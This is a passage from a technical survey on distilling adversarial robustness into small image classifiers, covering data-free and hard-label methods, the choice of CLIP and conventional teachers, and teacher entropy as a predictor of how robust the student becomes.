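Nayak and colleagues ran this with PGD-trained teachers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, three datasets of small images. The table gives their results in percent. The last column is 100 minus their "fooling rate", the share of images whose predicted class changes under attack.

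| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Prediction unchanged by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Robust teacher | 98.0 | 95.0 | 94.4 |
| MNIST | Student | 95.9 | 54.4 | 51.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Robust teacher | 75.2 | 73.4 | 87.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Student | 68.4 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust teacher | 67.0 | 46.5 | 39.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Student | 54.4 | 24.9 | 13.4 |

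The students kept between 54% and 57% of their teachers' accuracy under PGD. The MobileNetV2 that Goldblum and colleagues distilled on clean, real CIFAR-10 images kept 86%, although the networks differed.

The last column suggests the CIFAR-10 student did worse than 24.9%. Only 13.4% of its predictions stayed the same under attack, so at least 11.5 of the 24.9 points come from images it misclassified before the attack and classified correctly afterwards. An attack that raises the loss on the true label should almost never correct a mistake. The attack probably moved images away from the model's own prediction instead. The student classified at most 13.4% of the test images correctly both before and after the attack, compared with at most 39.1% for the teacher.

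A student of an ordinary CIFAR-10 teacher scored 15.2% under PGD, but only 0.1% of its predictions stayed the same under attack, so it had essentially no robustness. The robust teacher therefore did transfer some robustness to its student.

### The generator and the student

Each Data Impression requires a separate search that doesn't depend on what the student has already learned. Later methods train a generator, a network that turns random noise into images, alongside the student. *Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (2021) describes the basic setup, in which the generator is trained to increase the disagreement between teacher and student, and the student is trained to reduce it. Papers call this "adversarial" distillation even when no image has been perturbed, because the generator and student have opposing objectives.

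Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Out of Thin Air*, combined this game with adversarial training. The generator $g$ receives noise $z$ and a random class $y$ and produces an image $\hat{x}=g(z,y)$. Its loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(T(\hat{x}),\,y\big)\;-\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^t(\hat{x})\,\Vert\,S^t(\hat{x})\big)$$

The first term favours images that the teacher assigns to class $y$, which keeps them somewhat like the teacher's training data. The second favours images on which the student and teacher differ. Suppose that in a two-class problem the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3. The KL divergence is about 0.79, so the generator is rewarded for producing such images. Once the student also gives 0.9, the divergence is zero and the generator has to find other images.

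The student trains on perturbed versions $\hat{x}'$ of the generated images, which ten steps of PGD at 8/255 produce. It minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T^t(\hat{x}')\,\Vert\,S^t(\hat{x}')\big)$$

The generator takes one training step for every five the student takes. Wang and colleagues say they use ARD's loss, but their formula gives the perturbed image to both the teacher and the student, whereas ARD gives the teacher the clean image.

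### Why robustness is harder to pass on

Wang and colleagues explain the difficulty with a bound on how much the teacher's outputs can vary. If a teacher's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the image, then two images a distance $\Delta$ apart satisfy

$$|T(x_1)-T(x_2)|\;\le\;L\,\Delta$$

A robust teacher has a small $L$, roughly by definition. Generated images resemble one another more than real ones do, so the distance $\Delta$ between them is small too. The teacher's outputs on two images can differ by at most $L\Delta$. If $L$ is 10 and the images are 0.1 apart, that limit is 1. If $L$ is 1 and they are 0.05 apart, it is only 0.05, and the second image adds little to what the student learned from the first. Data-free adversarial distillation has both problems, while adversarial distillation with real images has only the small $L$ and ordinary distillation with real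 images has neither.

This is a useful intuition but not a proof. A lower ceiling on what the student could learn doesn't show that it learns less, particularly if it was far below the ceiling before. The argument also treats the size of the teacher's outputs as the amount of knowledge in them, although a classifier's probabilities always sum to 1.

With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' full method kept 78% of the teacher's clean accuracy and 61% of its accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it kept 76% and 64%, respectively.

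### Two remedies

The first remedy adjusts the distillation temperature during training. In a short experiment, Wang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature in steps made a student more robust than keeping it fixed or raising it. They reason that a high temperature makes the teacher's probabilities easier to match early on. Their rule sets the temperature from the average gap between the teacher's highest probability and the student's probability for the same class, multiplied by the number of classes $C$:

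$$t=\max\big(C\cdot\mathrm{mean}\,|T_c-S_c|,\;1\big)$$

With ten classes, a teacher at 0.70 and a student at 0.30 give a temperature of 4. If the gap shrinks to 0.05, the formula gives 0.5, so the temperature is set to its minimum of 1.

The second remedy sets $\lambda$, the weight on realism in the generator's loss. If this weight is too high, the generator produces images about which the teacher is nearly certain. A teacher output of 0.99 for "cat" tells the student hardly more than the label does. Wang and colleagues therefore use

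$$\lambda=\frac{1}{C\cdot\mathrm{mean}(\text{teacher's highest probability})}$$

On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ is 0.20 when the teacher's average confidence is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9.

They tested the parts separately with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack accuracy was 23.95% with the best fixed settings they tried, 26.24% with the adaptive temperature, 29.92% with the adaptive weight and 32.14% with both. Nearly all of the adaptive temperature's benefit came from using it in the student's loss. Using it only in the generator's loss added less than half a percentage point.

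The adaptive weight matters more, but the comparison with fixed weights may exaggerate the value of adapting it. Fixed weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave 22.47%, 24.21%, 8.59%, 8.96% and 8.78%. The adaptive rule sets the weight below 0.2 whenever the teacher's average confidence is above 0.5. No fixed weight between 0.1 and 0.3 was tested, and 0.15 or 0.2 might have closed some of the gap.

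### Compared with distillation on real images

Wang and colleagues compared their method with eight earlier ways of generating images, each followed by the same adversarial distillation. Their method gave both students the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 reached 32.14%, compared with 27.93% for the best earlier method, DeepInversion. On CIFAR-100 the lead was smaller, 19.19% against 17.38%. Some of the lead comes from the temperature in the student's loss, which the earlier methods did not use. Three of those methods gained about two points when Wang and colleagues added it.

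Distillation with real data works much better. The data-free method's CIFAR-10 teacher was the same WideResNet that Zi and colleagues used for RSLAD, so the ResNet-18 results are close to a direct comparison. RSLAD reaches 51.49% under AutoAttack, 19 points above the data-free student. Even plain adversarial training without a teacher was 14 points above it, with 17 points more clean accuracy, so a team that has the real images would gain nothing from the data-free method. AdaAD does better than RSLAD, with a ResNet-18 at 54.23% according to *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models*.

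In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) ran RSLAD with real images on both datasets. The table shows their results next to the data-free ones, in percent, under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The students differ, and the data-free ones had a larger teacher on CIFAR-100.

| Student | Training images | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
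| ResNet-50 | Real | 86.0 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 26.5 |
| MobileNetV3 | Real | 81.2 | 50.5 | 54.9 | 28.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Generated | 66.4 | 35.9 | 46.3 | 22.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | Generated | 61.2 | 31.7 | 41.8 | 20.8 |

The gap in robust accuracy is 17 to 19 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 to 8 points on CIFAR-100. It is narrower on CIFAR-100 partly because every model scores lower there.

The data-free figures are also slightly optimistic, because Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint from each training run with the highest accuracy under a PGD attack. Selecting that checkpoint requires labelled real images, which someone without the data would not have.

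Wang and colleagues found that each training step took only 13.6% longer than in the same distillation on real images, because most of the time goes into the student's own adversarial training.

### When the teacher gives only a class

All the methods above need the teacher's probabilities, and most need its weights so that gradients can pass through it. A company that offers a classifier over the internet may return only the top class for each image (a hard label). *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that these labels are enough to copy much of a robust model. The paper presents this as a threat to the company, but it is still distillation, with the company's model as the teacher.

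Since no gradient can pass through the teacher, the method trains the generator with gradients from the student instead. The generator learns to make images that the student assigns to a chosen class, and another loss spreads each batch evenly over the classes. Label smoothing, which softens the target labels, and image augmentation keep the generator from exploiting quirks of the half-trained student. The method keeps every batch in a memory bank, because a student trained only on the newest images forgets what it learned from earlier ones.

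A hard label tells the student little about an image that clearly belongs to one class. It is more useful near a boundary. If the student gives cat and dog 0.5 each and the teacher answers "dog", the student's boundary is probably in the wrong place there. Yuan and colleagues therefore move each generated image toward the student's uncertainty in ten steps, with $H$ for the entropy of its probabilities:

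$$x_{i+1}=x_i+s\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla H\big(S(x_i)\big)$$

Yuan and colleagues change images to maximise prediction entropy and call the results high-entropy examples. Unlike PGD, the method sets no perturbation radius, because the images don't need to look natural. The student then trains on these examples with cross-entropy, using the teacher's hard labels. An earlier method, uncertain examples, pushed images toward equal probability for every class. Yuan and colleagues found that this moved images to the few places where all the classes meet, whereas maximising entropy spread them along the class boundaries.

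With a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student on CIFAR-10, the student reached 77.86% accuracy on clean images and 39.51% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.57% and 47.91% for the teacher. Using generated images with uncertain examples, the student reached 34.41% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training on generated images with the teacher's labels reached only 36.15% on clean images and 11.43% under AutoAttack. In the hard-label setting, copying the teacher's decision boundary worked much better than adversarially training the student on poor images.

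The next table follows CIFAR results from real images to hard labels. "Kept" is the student's attacked accuracy as a share of the teacher's.

| Method | Teacher's output used | Dataset and attack | Teacher | Student | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD, real images | Probabilities | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 53.08 | 51.49 | 97% |
| Data Impressions | Probabilities | CIFAR-10, PGD | 46.53 | 24.92 | 54% |
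| *Out of Thin Air* | Probabilities | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 53.08 | 32.14 | 61% |
| *Out of Thin Air* | Probabilities | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 30.03 | 19.19 | 64% |
| Hard labels | Top class only | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 47.91 | 39.51 | 82% |
| Hard labels | Top class only | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 26.84 | 19.30 | 72% |

Removing the real images reduces robustness a lot. Removing the probabilities as well did not reduce it further, and the hard-label student is the most robust of the data-free ones on CIFAR-10. This probably doesn't mean that hard labels are better than probabilities, because Yuan and colleagues' student had the same architecture as its teacher, which makes copying easier, and also benefited from the memory bank and strong augmentation. Architecture doesn't explain everything, since a ResNet-18 copying a WideResNet-34-10 still reached 34% to 38%, depending on how the WideResNet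 had been trained. A natural next test would be to combine the high-entropy examples with the teacher's probabilities.

The main drawback is the number of teacher queries, 38.4 million for CIFAR-10. Yuan and colleagues say that halving this number lowers clean accuracy by about two points and robust accuracy by about three, but those figures are for halving the batch size. Halving the number of epochs or steps per epoch lowered clean accuracy by about four points and robust accuracy by four to five.

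### A clean teacher as well, and uneven classes

The data-free students also lose clean accuracy. *DERD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, ACM Multimedia 2024) addresses this with two teachers, one clean and one robust. According to *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), both teach the student on the same synthetic images, and a "stochastic gradient aggregation" step reconciles the updates from the two objectives. These objectives can conflict badly, as MMT-ARD's tests with an equal split between its two teachers showed.

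FERD addresses differences in robustness between classes. Li, Lu and colleagues compared a robust teacher with students from five data-free methods and found that the students were weak on the same classes as the teacher, but their robustness varied more across classes. An average can hide this, since a student with 32% robust accuracy overall may have almost none on cats.

All five methods generate the same number of images for every class, whereas FERD generates more for the weak classes. It attacks each generated image and measures the teacher's margin, the teacher's score for the true class minus its highest score for any wrong class. It then reverses the sign of each class's average margin and applies a softmax across the classes to get each one's share of new images. With average margins of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 for three classes, the shares are 22%, 33% and 45%.

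FERD also spreads the attacks over more wrong classes, because the students were much weaker against attacks aimed at some classes than at others. MOO-AD has a similar aim. On CIFAR-10 with a MobileNetV2 student, Li, Lu and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst class rose by 15.1 points under FGSM, a single-step attack, by 2.7 under 20-step PGD and by 6.4 under AutoAttack. The FGSM gain is the weakest evidence of the three, because single-step attacks are the easiest to withstand.

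### Adding generated images to real ones

Generated images seem much more useful when the real ones are also available. Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. A large enough network can become robust on its training images while its robustness on new images stalls or falls. Extra images reduce this overfitting.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) trained generative models, including a diffusion model, on the original training set alone and mixed their output with the real images. The best classifiers reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33.49% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, about nine and three points above the best earlier results without outside data. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* raised these to 70.69% and 42.67% with a newer diffusion model.

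A generator can help a classifier even when both are trained on the same images. Without the generator, the classifier would train on the same 50,000 images in every epoch. The generator adds millions of plausible variations, and the real images limit the harm from any that are unrealistic. A data-free student trains without the real images, so it lacks this safeguard.

The same images could also be used in adversarial distillation, which would avoid a labeling problem. Adversarial training needs a label for every generated image, and the label is wrong if the generator drew something else. In distillation, the teacher gives its own probabilities for whatever the picture shows. The gain from extra images probably depends on how close the student already is to its teacher. Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18 came within two points of its teacher, so more images would probably add little unless the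 teacher improved too. With a teacher at 66% or 70%, the gap is wider and extra images could matter more, but a ResNet-18 may be too small to benefit from them.

### Obstacles to using a CLIP teacher

Nayak, Wang, Yuan and their colleagues report results only for convolutional classifiers with a fixed list of classes, not for CLIP. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the largest teacher in *Out of Thin Air*, a WideResNet-70-16, has about 267 million parameters, not far below the 304 million in CLIP ViT-L/14's image encoder.

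The papers themselves name several difficulties that would apply to CLIP:

- **Batch normalisation.** Nayak and colleagues point out that methods such as DeepInversion work only on networks with these layers. FERD's generator uses them too, so it would meet the problems with CLIP that the previous section described.
- **The gap in capacity.** With three earlier generation methods, Wang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 stopped benefiting as its teacher grew. Their own method suffered less from this, which they credit to the adaptive temperature.
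- **The number of images.** Nayak and colleagues needed more Data Impressions as the datasets became harder. The student in Yuan and colleagues' study needed 38.4 million queries for ten classes of 32-pixel images. A CLIP encoder usually takes 224-pixel images, which have 49 times as many pixels.

The formulas in *Out of Thin Air* would also need changing for datasets with many classes. With 1,000 classes, a confidence gap of 0.4 gives a temperature of 400, which would make the teacher's probabilities almost uniform. An average confidence of 0.5 gives $\lambda = 0.002$, which would barely push the generator to make images of the right class.

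Other parts would carry over more easily. Data Impressions needs a vector for each class, which CLIP's text vectors could provide. The VQGAN searches that Chen, Wei and their colleagues used on CLIP don't depend on batch normalisation. At least for methods that train the student only on unperturbed images, the teacher would have to be a CLIP already made robust by TeCoA or FARE. With an ordinary CLIP as teacher, the student's robustness would have to come from training on attacks against itself, which worked badly on generated images in Yuan and colleagues' hard-label test.

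## Foundation-model teachers compared with conventionally trained robust teachers

Most teachers in the previous section became robust through adversarial training on the task's own images. Anyone who needs a small robust classifier could distill it from such a teacher, usually a WideResNet, or from a CLIP model made robust by fine-tuning. The obvious way to compare the two is to train the same student with each, using the same data, attack and perturbation radius.

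A literature search found no such experiment. The search did not cover adversarially trained DINOv2 models or conventional robust teachers trained on the full ImageNet, so it may have missed one involving those models.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a student of a robust CLIP reaches 50% robust accuracy and a student of a WideResNet reaches 45%. Even with the same data, attack and radius, the difference would be hard to credit to CLIP without three controls:

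- The same student, adversarially trained without a teacher. Its score shows how much of either result comes from the student's own training on attacked images.
- A conventional teacher that is as robust as the CLIP teacher on the student's task. Otherwise the five points may only mean that one teacher was stronger.
- The same starting weights for every student. A student that starts from CLIP's weights has already benefited from 400 million captioned images, whichever teacher it gets.

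The table shows what four of the earlier studies included.

| Study | CLIP teacher | Conventional robust teacher | Student without a teacher | Student starts from | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APD | Ordinary | No | Yes | CLIP | 1/255 |
| HPT-GPD | Ordinary, with one robust variant | No | Yes | CLIP | 1/255 |
| MOO-AD | Robust | No | Yes | CLIP | 2/255 |
| RSLAD | No | Yes | Yes | No CLIP weights | 8/255 |

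None of the CLIP studies includes a conventionally trained robust teacher. In MOO-AD's ablation, a robust ViT-L/14 teacher with untargeted adversaries beat TeCoA by five points, but this doesn't show whether a WideResNet teacher would have done as well.

Separate studies have tested each kind of teacher on TinyImageNet. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* reports 51.88% robust accuracy for a student of an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used a conventional WideResNet teacher, and their best student reached 23.42%. The 28-point gap cannot be used to compare the teachers, because the CLIP student was a pretrained ViT-B/32 tested against ten-step PGD at 1/255, while the other was a small ResNet tested against AutoAttack at 8/255.

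### Why 2/255 on large images is not a milder 8/255

At 2/255 each pixel value can move only a quarter as far as at 8/255, but the 224-pixel images in most CLIP studies have 49 times as many values as CIFAR images. If an attacker moves all $d$ of them to the limit, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$:

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 1.74 \quad\text{(CIFAR)}, \qquad \tfrac{2}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 3.04 \quad\text{(224 pixels)}$$

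By that measure, the attack on the large image is larger. But the large image also contains more evidence about what it shows, so length is no better than the radius as a guide to difficulty. The number of classes also differs, so a random guess is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

No conversion factor can correct for a difference in perturbation radius, because the radius can change the ranking of teachers even when the dataset and student stay the same. Lee and Chung (2026) found that the best of four CIFAR-10 teachers at 8/255 was not the best at 2/255.

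### The nearest designs

Deng, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers*, combined teachers with different architectures. Their method, DARHT, gives a ResNet-18 student a separate set of outputs for each teacher's logits. It weights teacher $j$ by

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\mathrm{CE}(T_j(x),y)}}{\sum_k e^{-\mathrm{CE}(T_k(x),y)}}$$

$e^{-\mathrm{CE}}$ is the probability that a teacher assigns to the true class, so two teachers that assign it 0.8 and 0.4 get weights of two-thirds and one-third.

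One experiment on CIFAR-100 compared three pairs of teachers: two adversarially trained ResNet-164s, two ordinary vision transformers, and a robust WideResNet with a robust transformer. The mixed pair produced the best student. But the ordinary transformers had no adversarial training, and the teachers' accuracy on the student's training data ranged from 60% to nearly 100%, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

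A second test is better controlled because every teacher in it was adversarially trained. Sets that mixed architectures again did better than sets with only one. A set of two WideResNets and two ViT-B/32s beat the next best set by up to 2.5 points on clean images and up to 6.1 under Auto-PGD, the first of AutoAttack's four attacks. Part of this gain may be because it had more teachers than the other sets.

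DARHT also lacks a ResNet-18 control, because its adversarially trained baselines without a teacher are WideResNets. They don't show how the ResNet-18 would perform alone. The student also uses random dropout and averages several passes, and this randomness can make gradient attacks look weaker than they are. None of the teachers in these tests was a vision-language model.

Large CLIP models are usually transformers, while conventional robust teachers are usually convolutional, so comparing them as teachers also compares architectures. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that robustness can transfer between the two types if the student learns to match the teacher's input gradients, which measure how the output responds to each pixel. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares the ordinary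 accuracy of 25 very small transformers trained with different teachers. Among transformer teachers, those most similar to the student worked best. Among the others, the least similar worked best, and a convolutional teacher gave the best result overall. A fair test of CLIP should therefore include a conventional robust transformer as well as a WideResNet.

Zhou and colleagues did compare several teachers under natural shifts, where no attacker is involved, and found CLIP generally the best, though even a ResNet-50 made robust only by image augmentation passed some robustness on to its student. Work on language-guided adversarial training doesn't show which kind of teacher is better either. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), for example, uses text to guide the adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP itself, which is a way to prepare a teacher.

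### Fifteen conventional teachers for one student

There is much better evidence on how conventional teachers differ from one another. Lee and Chung (2025) distilled 15 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench into a ResNet-18, using six methods for each, including ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher reached 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

They call a teacher effective if its students average more than three points above that baseline, and ineffective if they average more than three points below it. Three teachers fell into each group. The table shows seven of the 15 teachers, each labeled with its lead author's name. WRN-94-16 is a WideResNet with 94 layers and 16 times the standard width. The next subsection explains the last column.

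| Teacher | Network | Teacher, AutoAttack | Students, average AutoAttack | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 43.17 | 20% |
| Wang | WRN-70-16 | 70.69 | 46.40 | 37% |
| Rebuffi | WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.20 | 68% |
| Gowal | WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 42.05 | 15% |
| Carmon | WRN-28-10 | 59.53 | 48.50 | 65% |
| Chen | WRN-34-10 | 56.94 | 51.87 | 98% |
| Sehwag | ResNet-18 | 55.54 | 45.37 | 37% |

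Students of the most robust teacher did worse than the same network trained without a teacher, and the best teacher was one of the least robust. A MobileNetV2 student also stayed below its TRADES baseline with the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers under all six methods.

Teacher size does not fully explain the differences between students, though the usual explanation is that a small student cannot follow a much larger teacher. The Wang and Rebuffi teachers have the same architecture, yet their students differ by almost four points. Across the four WRN-28-10 teachers, the student average ranged from 41.81% to 48.50%. Weak teachers aren't consistently better either. Sehwag's was the least robust of the 15, and its students also fell short of TRADES.

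These results also cast some doubt on the expectation that teachers made more robust by training on generated images will pass on more robustness through adversarial distillation. The Wang and Gowal teachers trained on generated images, but Rebuffi's did too and was a good teacher. Generated images alone therefore don't make a teacher bad.

### Adversarial examples that transfer to the teacher

Lee and Chung looked for what the good teachers had in common and found it in how they respond to attacks on the student. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation that an attack finds against the student, and $\delta_T$ the one it finds against the teacher. They call an image a transferable adversarial sample if

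$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\Vert T(x)\big)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\Vert T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

A student's adversarial example transfers when the teacher's output on it is closer to the teacher's output on an example made to attack the teacher than to its output on the clean image. Suppose a teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 on the clean photograph and 0.50 when attacked directly. If it gives "cat" 0.60 on the student's adversarial example, the left side of the inequality is 0.31 and the right side is 0.02, so the example transfers. If it gives "cat" 0.85, the two sides are 0.01 and 0.27, so the example does not transfer. The teacher still answers "cat" in the first case, so an example can transfer without fooling the teacher.

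When attacks on the student don't affect the teacher, the teacher's target is almost the same as the true label, and the student loses the benefit of soft targets. Training is then close to plain adversarial training, which reached only 40.85% in this setup because of robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. With RSLAD, students of the Gowal teacher lost 7.01 points between their best and last epochs under PGD, compared with 0.15 for students of the Chen teacher.

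Lee and Chung tested the role of confidence by mixing the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs in increasing proportions. They trained students on different halves of the data and measured how much the students' outputs under attack disagreed. The disagreement rose steadily with the share of the true label, and robust overfitting also rose. This is stronger evidence than the correlation across teachers, because only the teacher's confidence changed.

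The share of transferable examples is less useful for choosing a teacher in advance, because Lee and Chung calculated it with students already trained under each teacher. The share also depends on the student. With the same Bartoldson teacher, a different training method raised it from 20% to 33%.

Their own method, SAAD, weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example, so images on which the teacher stays certain get little weight. With the Bartoldson teacher, a ResNet-18 reached 50.34% under AutoAttack with SAAD and 44.94% with the best earlier method. A team could do better by changing the teacher. The Chen teacher is 17 points less robust than Bartoldson's, but a student trained with it using an existing method, IGDM, reached 53.45%.

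The pattern is also less clear on other datasets. Lee and Chung classify their TinyImageNet teacher as ineffective, yet all six earlier methods beat TRADES with it by 4 to 9 points (17.73% to 22.52%, compared with 13.33% for TRADES). On CIFAR-100, three of the six did better than TRADES and three did worse.

### Images that a small student cannot learn robustly

In their ICML 2026 paper, Lee and Chung look for the cause in the training images. For each student architecture, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the Bartoldson, Gowal, Rebuffi and Chen teachers. They took each network at the epoch when its robust test accuracy peaked and attacked all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD. An image counts as robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under this attack.

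For a ResNet-18, this set has 5,217 images. It has 8,979 for the smaller MobileNetV2, 1,697 for a WRN-28-10 and 1,559 for a WRN-34-10. Larger networks can learn most of these images, so they can't all be mislabelled or meaningless. (The figure of 1,559 also appears for the WRN-34-10 in the CIFAR-100 results, so one of the two is probably a copying slip. The trend holds without it.)

An image is "unlearnable" here if the student misclassifies it at the point in training when the student's test performance is best. With further training, the student fits these images too, apparently by memorising them. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the 5,217 unlearnable images and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on the result. The network still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on them, and its test accuracy followed about the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal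 number of learnable images seriously hurt performance. The correct labels on the unlearnable images therefore did almost nothing to help the student on new images.

### The two-layer model

Lee and Chung then prove that such images can make a confident teacher harmful, in a simplified setting. Each image consists of patches. One patch holds a signal that determines the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the others hold random noise. In most images the signal is a feature $u$, and in a few it is a different feature $v$:

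$$\text{signal patch} = \begin{cases}\alpha\,y\,u & \text{learnable image}\\ \alpha\,y\,v & \text{unlearnable image}\end{cases}$$

The student is a two-layer network whose weights must stay perpendicular to $v$, so it can't use that feature. The proof compares two teachers that are both robust on the learnable images. The good teacher also ignores $v$ and gives each class a probability of one half on unlearnable images. The bad teacher uses $v$ and gives the correct class a probability close to one on those images.

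For the true class, the gradient of the distillation loss is the student's probability minus the teacher's. On an unlearnable image, the student's probability starts near 0.5. The good teacher also assigns 0.5, so the gradient is $0.5-0.5=0$ and the image does not change the student. A bad teacher assigns 0.99, so the gradient is $-0.49$, which pushes the student to become more confident. The student can only do this by using the noise patches, so it memorises them.

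Under the theorem, the student learns $u$ with either teacher. With the good teacher, the student's robust error on new learnable images goes to zero. With the bad teacher, it stays at about one half or more, because the attacker can exploit the memorised noise to override $u$. Plain adversarial training fails in the same way if the training set contains unlearnable images, but succeeds without them. A small constant number of unlearnable images can be enough to cause the failure, even as the training set grows.

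The proof makes the strong assumption that the student cannot detect $v$, whereas a real ResNet-18 has no clean boundary between the features it can and cannot detect. It also assumes that the training attack changes only the signal patch, while the attacker at test time can change the noise patches as well. A student also trained against attacks on its noise patches might memorise less. Lee and Chung present this restriction on the training attack as an idealisation in which distillation still fails, but it may contribute to the failure.

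Their test on real images supports this account. They built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. With plain adversarial training or the Gowal teacher, a ResNet-18's robust test accuracy fell as the share of unlearnable images grew. With the Chen teacher, it stayed stable, and the student never reached 100% robust accuracy on its training images, as one would expect if it was ignoring some of them.

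### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

If confidence on unlearnable images does the harm, one can measure it before distilling anything. For the unlearnable set $U$ and $C$ classes, the criterion is the teacher's average entropy

$$H = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\Big(-\sum_{c=1}^{C} T_c(x'_i)\ln T_c(x'_i)\Big)$$

where $x'_i$ is an adversarial example against the student. With ten classes, $H$ can range from 0 to 2.30. A prediction that gives one class 99% and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.08. Nobody needs to train 60 networks to apply this, because the images that one adversarially trained student gets wrong at its peak serve as a substitute for $U$.

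Across 19 RobustBench teachers, this entropy correlated with the student's final robust accuracy at above 0.9, while the teacher's own robust accuracy did not predict the student's. Entropy isn't enough on its own, because a teacher that assigned 10% probability to every class on every image would have the highest possible entropy and teach the student nothing. The criterion is useful for choosing among teachers that are already robust.

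The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 student with two of the teachers. The low-entropy teacher (0.059) is a WRN-70-16 with 66.10% AutoAttack accuracy, and the high-entropy teacher (1.882) is a WRN-34-20 with 57.71%. "Drop" is the fall in robust test accuracy from its peak to the end of training.

| Method | Low-entropy teacher, AutoAttack | Drop | High-entropy teacher, AutoAttack | Drop |
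|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07 | 8.04 | 49.62 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49 | 7.62 | 48.66 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40 | 7.42 | 49.86 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51 | 8.03 | 52.08 | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91 | 5.06 | 52.73 | 0.71 |

The high-entropy teacher performs about ten points better on average, although it is more than eight points less robust. Clean accuracy is almost the same (85.10% and 84.33%). The method matters much less than the teacher.

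These results are from the end of training, but many teams keep the best epoch instead. Under 20-step PGD, the students average 54.97% and 42.46% at the end, a gap of 12.5 points. Adding back their average drops from peak accuracy, 0.53 and 7.23 points, gives a gap of about 5.8 points. Keeping the best epoch would remove over half of the gap, assuming Lee and Chung measured the drops with the same attack.

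The radius matters at least as much. They repeated the experiment at five radii with a ResNet-18 and the four teachers they had used to find the unlearnable set. The numbers beside the names are the teachers' entropies, and the other figures are the students' robust accuracies in percent.

| Radius | Unlearnable images | Chen (1.906) | Rebuffi (1.582) | Bartoldson (0.872) | Gowal (0.198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
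| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18 | 81.42 | 79.89 | 79.46 |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03 | 71.13 | 66.70 | 65.47 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37 | 62.12 | 55.05 | 52.34 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47 | 53.48 | 44.39 | 41.85 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11 | 44.46 | 37.27 | 35.31 |

At a radius of 2/255, almost no image is unlearnable, and students trained by different teachers score within two points of one another. At 8/255, the students' scores are nearly 14 points apart. The match between the two columns of evidence is good support for the theory. It also means that how good a teacher is depends on the student and the radius.

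### A CLIP study without attacks

Tuchinda, Pengpun and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students*, studied a similar question about CLIP models, without adversarial attacks. They distilled five CLIP-style teachers into four small image encoders on CC12M, using the CLIP-KD losses. They then connected each student to a small language model and tested how well the pair answered questions about images. The table gives results for a ViT-Tiny student with 5.5 million parameters. The question-answering scores are averages over 16 tests, with the language model Qwen2-0.5B. DFN models are CLIP models trained on filtered web data, and SigLIP is a CLIP-style model from Google.

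| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher, questions | Student, questions | Student, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 428 million | 38.79 | 30.41 | 25.30 |
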